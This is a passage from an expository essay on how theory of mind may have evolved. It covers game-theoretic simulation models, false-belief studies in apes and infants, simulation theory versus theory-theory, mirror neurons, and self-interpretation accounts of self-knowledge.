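In pure competition, depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 died out in that order, leaving only depth 4. In pure coordination, depth 0 also disappeared quickly, but the population settled at one third depth 1 and two thirds depth 2.

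A simplified calculation shows how shallow agents can survive. Suppose two depth-1 agents each insist on their favourite tree and get −1. A depth-1 agent with a depth-2 partner gets its way, so it earns 2 and the partner earns 0.5. Two depth-2 agents always meet at one of the trees, and each earns 1.25 on average. If a share x of the population has depth 1, then

average payoff at depth 1 = −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x

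average payoff at depth 2 = 0.5x + 1.25(1 − x) = 1.25 − 0.75x

The two are equal when x is one third, as in the simulation. When depth-1 agents are rare, they mostly meet partners that give way to them, but when they are common, they keep running into each other.

Devaine and colleagues also mixed the two games. The more rounds each pair played, the less coordination it took to keep depth 4 from dominating. Depth 0 survived only when agents met just once. They then added agents that play the fixed strategy game theory recommends, which never survived, and reinforcement learners, which survived only in games of up to about eight rounds. Under these assumptions, selection favours some theory of mind, but often only a shallow form. This can explain why people rarely reason many steps deep without assuming any disadvantage to growing a larger brain.

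Devaine and colleagues report that their agents choose the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma at every depth of reasoning, so theory of mind alone can't explain altruism. Nor does cooperation always require theory of mind. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston's *Game Theory of Mind* (2008) models a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. Shallow reasoners go for the rabbit, while deep reasoners cooperate to catch the stag. But shallow reasoners given suitable prosocial preferences behave exactly like deep ones. An observer who sees two hunters cooperate therefore can't tell whether they are reasoning deeply about each other or just value each other's success.

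Cooperation may also demand more reasoning in real life than in the coordination game, because people can choose whom to cooperate with. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) argues that this choice makes it useful to notice when someone is being generous to look good, and to anticipate that others will notice the same about you. In an experiment with 230 people, participants read about someone who did a good deed in front of an audience, and they inferred the person's concern for reputation from changes in the audience's importance. In an economic game with 87 people, players changed their strategy depending on whether observers could see their reputational motives.

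### A world that keeps changing

In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) studied what happens when games keep changing, unlike hide and seek, which has the same rules every time. In the simplest version of their model, one player goes left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes on that side. The first player knows how much it would like each of the four outcomes, but not which ones the second player prefers. Occasionally a new outcome appears, such as an unfamiliar fruit.

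Naive players treat every game as a separate problem. They can play a familiar game with any degree of skill, but in a new one they can go only by their own payoffs. Sophisticated players watch what the second player chooses and remember its preferences. If it once took a fig over a nut, they expect it to do so again in a new game.

The sophisticated players have far less to learn. With 20 outcomes, there are 160,000 possible games, one for each way to fill the four places, but only 190 pairs of outcomes to compare. Adding a 21st outcome creates 34,481 new games but only 20 new pairs. If the players get about 400 games before another outcome is added, they can see most of the new pairs but only a tiny fraction of the new games.

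Robalino and Robson let the number of games between new outcomes grow as the number of outcomes raised to a power α. They prove that in this version, sophisticated players who make the best use of what they have learned eventually take over the population if new outcomes arrive at a moderate rate, with α between 1 and 3, even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up, and if it is above 3, naive players have time to become familiar with most games.

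They illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When a group of vervets is losing a fight, one of them sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have called by accident during a fight, found that this helped, and done it again. Either could explain the call, but only a caller that understands the fear could exploit it in a new way. Robalino and Robson's players need to learn only others' preferences, though, and the proof doesn't require them to consciously understand other minds.

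### Reasoning with mistakes

Devaine and colleagues' agents make the best possible use of their evidence, which people often don't. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that make mistakes in their reasoning. These agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking 80% of a resource or to let the resource double.

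| Step | Who decides | Player 1 gets if they take | Player 2 gets if they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | – | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, player 2 does better by taking (3.20 instead of 1.60). Player 1 can foresee this and should take at step 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 should take at step 2, and player 1 should take at step 1. The players then get 0.40 and 0.10, although both would have got more if they had waited until the end. In experiments, people usually stop somewhere in the middle.

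In Lenaerts and colleagues' model, each agent inherits a belief about how early others will take and a recursion depth from 0 to 4. An agent of depth 0 takes at the step in its belief. An agent of depth 2 that starts with step 3 might reason, "You think I'll take at step 3, so you'll take at step 2, so I should take at step 1." At each stage of this reasoning, the agent may settle on a step too early or too late.

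In simulated populations of 500, reasoning about others evolved under a wide range of conditions. When Lenaerts and colleagues fitted the error rate and the strength of selection to human experiments, the error rate was about 19% and the most common depth of reasoning was 2. The agents also evolved to be too optimistic, expecting others to wait longer than they did. This optimism offset their reasoning, which tended to make them take earlier. Many agents therefore did well by acting on mistaken beliefs about others.

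Because Lenaerts and colleagues chose these settings to fit human behaviour, the match is weak evidence that people evolved this way. The result also depends on which of three methods of reasoning the agents used, since the other two fitted the human data best when most agents had depth 0 or 1. This kind of reasoning is worth having only if waiting offers a real chance of gain. When the resource stayed the same size instead of doubling, depth 0 became the most common and the optimism vanished.

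### Playing hide and seek with primates

These models show what selection could favour, and researchers can look for its results in living primates. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, had 39 animals from seven species play hide and seek against familiar zookeepers. A keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal got it by pointing to the correct hand. In some sessions the keeper favoured one hand 65% of the time. In others, the keeper followed a depth-0 or depth-1 algorithm designed to outwit the animal.

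The animals did well against the keeper who favoured one hand, but lost to both algorithms, which people had beaten in an earlier experiment. Devaine and colleagues compared each animal's choices with ten models of learning, six of which involved at least a rudimentary theory of mind. The probability that a species learned in one of those six ways ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees.

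The apes' choices best matched "influence learning", learning how one's own choices affect the other player's next choice. It is simpler than depth-1 reasoning, and Devaine and colleagues regard it as a precursor of theory of mind. Monkeys and lemurs relied more on trial and error. Most people had played like depth-2 agents. Oddly, the species with larger brains won less often. The apes seem to have treated the keepers, who fed them every day, as partners trying to help. They kept pointing to the same hand as if the keeper would learn to put the fruit there, which made them easy to outwit.

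Signs of theory of mind were more common in species with larger brains (a correlation of 0.75), but not in species that live in larger groups (−0.22, well within chance). Devaine and colleagues suggest that theory of mind may be a by-product of selection for general intelligence. These results are evidence against the simplest version of Humphrey's hypothesis, but seven species are too few to settle the matter, and group size is a poor measure of how complicated a species' social life is.

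### Apes and infants

If natural selection built some theory of mind into primates, apes should show it without teaching, and human infants should show it very early. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. The apes watched short films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a man sees someone in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks, and then goes away. While he is gone, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then leaves. As the man returned, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen King Kong. King Kong's real location can't explain this, since he was no longer in either haystack.

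Heyes replied that colours and movements in the films might have drawn the apes' eyes. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the effect disappeared. The apes might instead have learned a rule that people search where they last saw something. Kano and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by letting apes handle a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, some apes could see through theirs and others couldn't. All of them then watched a film in which an object moved while a man was behind such a barrier. Only the apes whose own barrier had blocked their view expected him to search where the object had been. They could not have learned this from watching people with the barrier, so they must have used their own experience to work out what he could see.

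*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* counts macaques, too, among the primates that have passed false-belief tests. It proposes that theory of mind emerged in early primates, but notes that the matter is controversial. The macaque result is hard to reconcile with the hide-and-seek experiment, in which monkeys showed little sign of theory of mind. An animal may be able to anticipate where someone will look without being able to use that ability to win a game.

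There is also evidence that apes act on what others don't know. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Krupenye hid a treat under one of several cups while a bonobo watched. An experimenter, who could see the hiding only some of the time, then looked for the treat and gave it to the bonobo if he found it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when he had not seen where the treat was hidden. Only three bonobos took part, and since they got the treat themselves, their pointing needn't have been an attempt to help him.

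The best-known evidence from human infants comes from Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005). In their study, 15-month-olds watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes, and in some cases the toy then moved without her seeing. Infants look longer at events they don't expect, and in those cases they looked longer when she reached for the toy's real location than when she reached for where she should have thought it was. Robalino and Robson take this as a sign that the ability to predict other minds is at least partly innate.

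Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds look in advance to where someone with a false belief will search. In 2021, Dora Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate, reported that two laboratories had failed to reproduce the result. Other teams have had similar trouble reproducing results from tests of this kind. These failures may mean that infants don't represent beliefs, or only that where they look is an unreliable measure. Either way, the infant evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2010.

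### Learning to read minds

Heyes and Chris Frith (2014) argue in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* that children learn from other people to reason explicitly about mental states, much as they learn to read print. They accept that infants may have a simpler way of anticipating behaviour. But a child learning to explain what someone believes has to find meaning in faces and actions, as a reader finds it in marks on a page. Both skills take years to learn, with help from experts. Parents, for example, help children understand minds by talking about what people want and think.

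The comparison with reading weakens two common arguments for an innate theory of mind. One is that particular brain regions specialise in it, and the other is that some people have specific difficulties with it, as the autistic children in the Sally and Anne experiment seemed to. Reading also has specialised brain regions, and dyslexia is a specific difficulty with reading, but writing is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection can't have produced a part of the brain for reading.

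Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together and the children began to create one. The first signers had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and those who joined later learned a richer language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave both groups a false-belief test that used pictures and required little language. The older signers, who were in their twenties, did worse than the younger ones. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their scores had improved. Language apparently helped them learn something they had not learned from decades of social experience. But the groups were small, and the older signers may have differed in other ways, such as having had less schooling.

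Nativists, who think people inherit the core of theory of mind, reply that language may help people use an understanding they already have. To pass a standard false-belief test, a child has to follow a story, remember what each character saw, and resist pointing to where the object really is. A three-year-old might understand beliefs but fail at one of these, and so might an adult who had little language as a child. Nativists also ask how a child could learn the word "think" from conversation without already having some idea of what thinking is, since nobody can point to a thought.

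This last argument is weaker than it looks, because children learn many words for things they can't see. A child can notice that people say "she thinks it's in the basket" when someone is about to look in the wrong place, and build up the idea of a belief from many such cases. The argument about the difficulty of the tests is better, but it relies on other evidence that young children understand beliefs, and much of that evidence comes from the infant experiments that have been hard to repeat.

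Twins offer another way to separate genes from upbringing. Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins and found that differences in their environments explained most of the differences in their theory of mind. This fits Heyes and Frith's view but doesn't refute the nativists, because twin studies can explain only why children differ. If genes gave every child the same basic ability, a twin study would not detect their effect.

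### Selection for learning

The simpler parts of the ability seem inherited, at least in the sense that they need no teaching. Apes, for example, keep track of what others have seen without anyone teaching them about beliefs. But the barrier experiment shows that apes also learn from experience, so they may mostly inherit a readiness to learn such things quickly. Explicit reasoning about beliefs, which people can put into words and nest several steps deep, seems to come much more from language and culture. Heyes makes a similar argument about emotional contagion, which she thinks people largely learn.

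Most of the models also combine selection and learning. Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players inherit a way of learning preferences, but no knowledge of what anyone prefers. Selection couldn't have supplied that knowledge, because the outcomes are new. Agents in Devaine and colleagues' model inherit a recursion depth, which is also a way of learning. A depth-1 agent is born assuming that its opponent learns from experience, and has to learn everything else about it during the game.

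Humphrey's account also includes culture. He described primate society as a "polytechnic school" for practical skills such as termite fishing, where young animals have time to experiment and elders to copy. Selection would then favour longer childhoods and longer lives among the experienced, and the mix of generations would make social life more complicated. If Heyes and Frith are right, human children also use this long childhood to learn how to think about other minds, and selection only had to make them good at learning this.

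## Do agents predict others by using their own minds as a model?

A child can learn about other minds by listening to conversation and watching what people do, and it may also be able to use its own mind as a model of everyone else's. Adam Smith thought we learn what another person feels in roughly this way. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each revived the idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended it soon afterwards. Their view, simulation theory, is that people typically work out what others think and will do by recreating the others' mental states in their own minds. The rival view, theory-theory, is that people apply general knowledge of how minds work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others argue that children develop this knowledge much as scientists develop theories.

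### Simulation and theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2026) uses an aeroplane to illustrate the difference between predicting from theory and predicting by simulation. Engineers can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or by building a model and observing it. People who predict others by simulation don't have to build a model, because they already have a mind that works like the other person's.

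Suppose Frank wants a coffee and believes that the Central Café sells it. On the theory view, people predict that he will go there by applying a law that someone who wants a thing, and believes that an action will get it, will usually take that action. They may apply this law without being able to state it. On the simulation view, people imagine wanting coffee and believing that the café sells it, then let their own decision-making run "off-line", disconnected from action. This produces a pretend decision to go to the café, which they attribute to Frank. Simulation theorists consider this simpler, since people who can make decisions don't also need to store a law about how decisions are made.

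Simulation theorists disagree about how simulation works. Goldman thinks people simulate a state, look inward to identify it, and then attribute it to the other person. Gordon thinks they don't need to look inward. They can imagine being Frank, ask whether the café sells coffee, and take their answer as what Frank believes. Heal restricts simulation mainly to reasoning, where one thought leads intelligibly to another. She thinks people would need some general knowledge about sleep to predict how a sleepless night will affect Frank's temper.

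The two theories predict different mistakes. A simulator that fails to keep its own beliefs and desires out of the simulation will attribute them to the other person. People often do this. In the "curse of knowledge", for example, they assume that others know what they know. Someone who relies on a theory should go wrong wherever the theory is wrong, even if their own mind would have given the right answer. A man convinced that rich people never worry about money will be surprised by a millionaire who does, even though he would worry in the same position.

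The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the frequency of self-centred errors as evidence for simulation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone using a theory also has to guess what the other person knows, and may start from their own knowledge. For example, a three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box makes a self-centred error. The child may be failing to set aside their own knowledge, as simulation theorists would expect, or may have a theory that doesn't yet include false beliefs.

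Simulation works least well for people who are very different from the simulator. It is hard to recreate a desire that one finds immoral or irrational, yet people sometimes predict such desires correctly, probably by using what they know about a culture or a mental illness. Daniel Dennett made a more general objection in 1987. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagines depends on his knowledge of physics, and he asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are much more like each other than like a bridge, so they can use their own thinking where Dennett would need physics. This is a good reply, but it works only to the extent that the two people are alike.

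Many theorists now combine the two views. For example, someone might use general knowledge to infer Frank's beliefs and desires, then use simulation to predict what he will decide. This avoids most of the objections, but a hybrid theory can explain almost any result unless it specifies when people simulate and when they use a theory.

The philosophers de Bruin and Michael (2018), in *Prediction Error Minimization as a Framework for Social Cognition Research*, propose a broader framework in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. A mismatch between the predicted and actual input is a prediction error. If you expect your teacup on the desk and don't see it, you can conclude that you were wrong or look behind the laptop. The predictions form a hierarchy, with edges and colours at the bottom, the cup above them, and the tea party above the cup. The same framework applies to other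 people. A person's movements let you predict where their limbs can go, a social norm lets you predict that they won't kiss strangers, and their beliefs may let you predict where they will look for something they lost years ago.

A hierarchy like this could include both simulation and theory. A watcher could begin by expecting others to do what it would do, and correct this as it learns how they differ. But de Bruin and Michael acknowledge that the framework makes precise predictions only with further assumptions. In one experiment, people found it harder to count the objects they could see when an avatar in the picture saw a different number. Other researchers got the same effect with an arrow, which has no perspective, so the effect may not be automatic perspective-taking. De Bruin and Michael suggest telling people that the avatar has poor eyesight, which should shrink the effect if it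 depends on learned expectations about whose gaze is worth following.

### Mirror neurons

Simulation theory seemed to gain direct support from a discovery in monkeys' brains. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Vittorio Gallese and his adviser Giacomo Rizzolatti were at the University of Parma in the summer of 1991, studying how monkeys' brains represent movement. They found that some neurons in an area that helps control grasping fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it only watched someone else do so. The team reported these neurons in 1992 and later named them mirror neurons.

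Some of these neurons respond to doing and seeing exactly the same act, such as picking up an object between thumb and finger. Others respond to a wider range of similar acts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes some that fire both when a monkey cracks a nut and when it only hears one being cracked. Some mirror neurons respond more strongly to a grasp that leads to eating than to one that leads to placing the food elsewhere. In people, most of the evidence is indirect, but researchers recorded individual mirror neurons in neurosurgical patients in 2010.

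Goldman and Gallese argued in 1998 that mirror neurons fit simulation theory. Writers soon credited mirror neurons with empathy, language and music too, and blamed faulty ones for autism and even obesity. Much of this has not held up. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons help people tell one type of grip from another and copy body movements, but don't help them infer intentions. Researchers had also failed to find support for the theory that "broken" mirror neurons cause autism.

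Mirroring has trouble explaining how observers recognize intentions, because one movement can serve many of them. A monkey may reach for a nut to eat it, hide it, or give it away, and an observer that copies the reach in its own motor system won't learn which. Defenders reply that these reaches differ slightly and that an observer could use the differences. Critics such as the philosopher Pierre Jacob suggest that the observer first works out the intention by other means, and that mirroring then helps predict the next movement.

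Recent recordings also show that the mirroring is far from exact. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 neurons in macaques that either grasped objects or watched a person grasp them. They analysed 240 of the 285 neurons that were active in both cases, and only 67 responded to the different grips in a similar order of strength when the monkey acted and when it watched. The main patterns of activity during watching accounted for 67% of the variation during watching, but only 27% during acting. A classifier trained on activity in one case could still identify the grip in the other, because of the 67 matching neurons. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*, had also found that most of the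 coding was not shared. A monkey's brain reuses some of the coding for its own actions when it watches others, but less than the name "mirror neuron" suggests.

The best evidence that reuse helps people understand others may come from emotions. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, people watched videos of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells, and part of the left anterior insula was active both times. Other studies have found similar overlaps for touch and pain. People with Huntington's disease, which damages this system, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in others. We would expect this if people recognise disgust by partly feeling it, but the disease also damages much else in the brain, so the two problems could have separate causes.

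### Where mirroring comes from

Researchers also disagree about why mirror neurons exist. On the standard account, natural selection favoured monkeys with a genetic tendency to develop them, because these monkeys understood others' actions better. Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Mirror neurons: From origin to function*, argue that individual learning produces them instead. When a baby monkey watches its own hand close on a nut, the neurons that respond to the sight fire at the same time as the neurons that drive the grasp. After enough repetitions, the sight alone activates the grasping neurons, even when the hand is someone else's. This is associative learning, the process that leads a dog to expect food when it hears a bell.

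If so, unusual experience should produce unusual mirroring. In a training experiment published in 2008, one group of people responded to the sight of a hand movement by moving a hand and to a foot movement by moving a foot, while another group did the opposite. Afterwards, brain areas that responded more to hand movements in the first group responded more to foot movements in the second. This would be hard to explain if the matching were fixed at birth. After long training, monkeys' mirror neurons can also come to respond to grasping with tools, which evolution can hardly have prepared them for.

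Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014), in *Associative learning alone is insufficient for the evolution and maintenance*, think this gives evolution too small a role. The training results do not rule out a genetic head start, because a system favoured by selection could still be flexible. But they weaken the inference that the function of mirror neurons must be to understand others.

Mirror neurons could still help agents use their own minds to predict others, even if they come from learning. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, point out that an association formed while watching one's own hand may help one make inferences about someone else's. In Nautilus' *Mirror neurons are essential but not in the way you think*, Heyes extends her comparison with reading to mirror neurons, since experience may also equip them for a job they didn't evolve to do.

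### Keeping self and other apart

An agent that uses its own machinery to predict others needs to keep track of which predictions are its own and which are theirs. Neuroscientists at University College London studied this in 2020. Participants saw a series of pink and yellow samples and estimated the chance of each colour, which kept drifting. They also estimated what another player believed. Both players saw some of the samples, and only the participant saw others. The other player also received false samples, which the participant could see and knew to be false.

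Each participant trained with two partners. One saw the same sample as the participant on 50% of trials, and the other on 12.5%. The next day, the participants played with both partners again while in a brain scanner, and this time each partner saw the same sample as the participant on a third of trials.

The participants were worse at tracking the true chance when they played with the partner who had shared more with them. To explain their choices, the researchers used a learning rule with a "leak" between the two players. Leaving out a term for forgetting, it is

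new estimate = old estimate + α × own prediction error + λ × partner's prediction error

where α is the learning rate and λ is the size of the leak. Suppose you think that the chance of pink is 60%, your partner thinks it is 30%, and your partner gets a false pink sample. Your partner's prediction error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If λ is 0.1, your own estimate rises by 0.07 to 67%, although you know the sample was false. Choices made with the high-sharing partner fitted a rule with a leak best, and choices made with the low-sharing partner fitted one without it.

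The brain scans showed a similar difference. A classifier could distinguish the participant's own prediction errors from the partner's by the pattern of activity, but only with the low-sharing partner. With the high-sharing partner, a program trained on the participant's own errors could estimate the size of the partner's. Participants whose brain activity showed more overlap between their own errors and the partner's also tended to have a larger leak (a correlation of 0.41). The training also affected a different task, in which participants judged what each partner's avatar could see.

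The boundary between self and other therefore seems to be partly learned, at least for this kind of signal. The results fit simulation theory well, because it would be odd for the signals to merge if people tracked their partners with a completely separate theory. But the signals were surprise at coloured samples, which is very different from joy or pain, and the researchers accept that the task may not involve any specifically social ability. The merging also made people less accurate. They partly lost track of whose surprise it was, whereas affective empathy involves sharing another person's feeling while knowing that it is theirs.

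### Three ways to respond to others

In *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019) model whether natural selection would favour simulation if it causes this sort of confusion. In the model, animals sometimes face a situation themselves, as actors, and sometimes watch another animal face one, as observers. For example, a monkey attacked by a rival may fight back. An observer would do best to keep clear and perhaps take the food that the fighters have dropped. But if the observer simulates the actor, it may start to fight too.

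The payoffs are as follows when the actor responds correctly to its own situation. If it doesn't, both animals get nothing.

| What the observer does | Observer gets | Actor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best response for itself | d⁻ | b − d⁺ |
| Does something useless | 0 | b |
| Copies the actor | −c⁻ | b + c⁺ |

Here b is what the actor gains by responding correctly, d⁻ is what the observer gains from its best response, and d⁺ is what the actor loses from that response. If the observer copies the actor, the observer loses c⁻ and the actor gains c⁺, as when a second monkey joins the fight on the first one's side. Mafessoni and Lachmann made copying the observer's worst option so that simulation would not be favored just because copying benefits the observer.

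They compare three strategies. An animal with a fixed strategy inherits a fixed response to each thing it might see others do. A learner has to discover the best responses by watching others. A simulator predicts what another animal will do from what it would do in that animal's place, and then chooses its own response.

The formulas are simplest if animals are born knowing how to respond when they are actors themselves. Let d be the observer's benefit (d⁻ in the table), μ the death rate, ε the rate at which the environment changes, λ the learning rate, and p the share of an animal's experience that it spends observing others. Then

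payoff of the fixed strategy = d × μ / (μ + ε)

payoff of learning from observation = d × pλ / (μ + ε + pλ)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of time the animal spends in the one environment that its inherited responses suit. The fraction in the second is the chance that a useful lesson arrives before the animal dies or the environment changes, either of which makes past lessons worthless. Useful lessons arrive at rate pλ, and death or a change in the environment occurs at a combined rate of μ + ε.

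Suppose the benefit is 5, the death rate is 1, the environment changes at rate 4 (about four times in an average lifetime), the learning rate is 50, and a tenth of experience comes from observing others. The fixed strategy yields 5 × 1/5 = 1. The animal that learns from observation does so at rate 0.1 × 50 = 5, so it gets 5 × 5/10 = 2.5.

The simulator's payoff doesn't depend on ε or p, because it already knows what it would do in the actor's place. It would get the full 5 if its simulations were perfect and it never copied the actor. With more realistic settings, close to those Mafessoni and Lachmann use, it gets about 3.2.

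| Rate of environmental change | Share of social experience | Fixed strategy | Learning from observation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Simulating others with one's own mind works best when the world changes fast and social experience is scarce. Inherited responses work best if nothing changes, and learning from observation works best if there is plenty to observe.

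The simulator still has the highest payoff without the assumption that it is born with the right behaviour, which may seem unrealistic in a changing world. If animals have to learn how to act, they do so in the 0.9 share of their experience spent acting, and each has a 90% chance of knowing the right action in the second row of the table. The payoffs of the fixed strategy and of learning from observation fall by a tenth, to 0.9 and 2.25, because the actor sometimes gets its own action wrong. The simulator's payoff falls further, to about 2.6, because both the actor and the simulator must have learned the action. It remains the highest because animals in this example have nine times as much experience of acting as of observing.

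### Why simulators sometimes copy

A simulator could avoid copying altogether by simulating very faintly, but it would then predict poorly. The next table shows this trade-off for the simulator in the example, which loses 3 each time it copies.

| Strength of simulation | Responds well | Copies the actor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53% | 0.05% | 2.63 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 0.6% | 3.11 |
| 0.225 | 65% | 2% | 3.21 |
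| 0.25 | 65% | 6% | 3.05 |
| 0.30 | 39% | 39% | 0.78 |

Selection would push the strength towards 0.225, where the animal copies in about 2% of encounters. At 0.15 it would copy far less, but it would also miss many chances to respond well. In the examples Mafessoni and Lachmann tested, simulators typically still copied in about 0.5 to 2% of interactions, although the model allowed inhibition to evolve.

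An animal could instead simulate strongly and raise the threshold for turning a simulated action into a real one. But the same circuits produce its own actions, so a high threshold might also stop it from fighting back when attacked. Mafessoni and Lachmann also point out that the simulator uses its own decision-making as a "black box". It doesn't know what response will come out until it has run the simulation, so it can't prepare to block that response in advance. Complete inhibition may be possible in familiar situations, where the animal has enough social information to know what to block.

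They suggest that emotional contagion arose this way, as a by-product of predicting others. This could also explain contagious yawning, since a needless yawn does so little harm that there is hardly any pressure to suppress it. People who compulsively repeat others' words or movements would be cases of failed inhibition.

### Copying relatives

Copying can be worthwhile if the actor is a relative, because relatives share genes. Mafessoni and Lachmann add a fraction r of the actor's payoff to the observer's, where r is the relatedness between actor and observer (one half for full siblings). Compared with doing nothing, copying is then worth rc⁺ − c⁻ and the selfish response is worth d⁻ − rd⁺, apart from a scaling factor.

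Suppose copying lowers the observer's fitness by 3 units, while the selfish response raises it by 5 and lowers the actor's by 5. For a sibling, effects on the actor count at half. If copying raises the actor's fitness by 3, a sibling that copies still loses 1.5 overall. If copying raises it by 12, because two monkeys can beat a rival that one cannot, the sibling gains 3 by copying and only 2.5 by the selfish response. Selection could then remove the inhibition towards siblings entirely.

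Relatedness doesn't always increase copying, however. While some inhibition remains, copying increases with relatedness only if

c⁺/c⁻ > d⁺/d⁻

In words, the ratio of the actor's gain from being copied to the observer's cost must be larger than the ratio of the actor's loss from the selfish response to the observer's gain. If the first ratio is smaller, closer relatives should copy each other less. In reality, contagious yawning and the copying of facial expressions are stronger between relatives and friends. Mafessoni and Lachmann therefore propose that simulation first evolved for prediction, and that selection among relatives later extended its use to cooperation.

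### How far the model goes

In this model, an agent has much less reason to use its own mind to predict others when they are very unlike it. Mafessoni and Lachmann also tried a version in which two animals have a 50% chance of needing different responses to the same situation. The simulator then fails half the time, and in the example above its payoff falls to about 1.6. The payoff from learning by observation also falls, because the animal has to learn about two kinds of actor, but at about 1.7 it is now slightly higher. Simulation does better again if the environment changes fast enough.

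The model also favors the simulator by giving it a fixed chance of turning its prediction into the right response, however often the world changes, while its rival has to learn each response from scratch. The rival learns what to do in one situation at a time and, unlike Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players, can't apply what it has learned to a new one, so it isn't a very good theorist. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect simulation where experience of others is scarce, but doesn't show that simulation would beat a learned theory of how others behave.

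The behavior that evolves in the model also falls far short of concern. Mafessoni and Lachmann define empathy strictly, as helping that works through a shared state, and make no claims about sympathy without one. They suggest that an observer that catches another's distress may sometimes help in order to relieve its own. Batson calls this personal distress and distinguishes it from concern. They expect it to explain only a small fraction of apparently selfless acts. Copying also helps the actor only in the right circumstances. A monkey that catches another's anger may join its fight, but one that catches another's fear may run away.

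## Does predicting others lead an agent to model itself?

An agent can use its own mind to predict others without knowing much about that mind. Mafessoni and Lachmann's simulator, for example, runs its own decision-making and uses the result as its prediction. But others may be trying to predict the agent too. In hide and seek, a monkey that wants to know where its partner will look has to consider where the partner expects it to hide, so it needs some idea of its own usual behavior. Several philosophers and scientists think people know their own minds by using an ability that first served to read the minds of others.

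### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own thoughts in much the same way as they know other people's. On his view, natural selection gave people a system for interpreting others, which they also use to interpret themselves. It infers beliefs and decisions, which it can't observe directly, from evidence such as a person's behaviour, their situation, and the words they hear in their head. People have far more of this evidence about themselves than about anyone else, so self-knowledge feels direct even though it is an interpretation.

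Carruthers relies heavily on cases in which people misinterpret themselves. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the pair they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had made any difference. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that they have to infer what they believe, which is the more surprising part of Carruthers' theory.

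Children provide better evidence. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds then said they had thought all along that there were pencils inside. Children who made this mistake about themselves also tended to make it about other people, as we would expect if they use one ability for both.

The main difficulty for Carruthers is that some animals seem to monitor their own minds despite having little theory of mind. Robert Hampton (2001) showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between a memory test and a smaller but guaranteed reward. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, as if they knew when they remembered. Carruthers replies that a monkey may simply find the test less attractive when no picture comes to mind, which doesn't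 require it to represent its own memory. That would explain the result, but a critic could explain away much of the evidence for theory of mind in animals in the same way.

### Awareness as a model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano applies a similar idea to consciousness. A brain can't process everything at once, so it attends to some signals more than others. According to Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain also builds a simplified model of its attention, much as it builds a model of the body. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) quotes his example of a ventriloquist's puppet. The audience knows that the puppet has no mind, but when it looks around and reacts, people can't help seeing it as aware. Graziano thinks this happens because their brains automatically model what the puppet is attending to. In his theory, people conclude that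 they are aware themselves because their brains also model their own attention.

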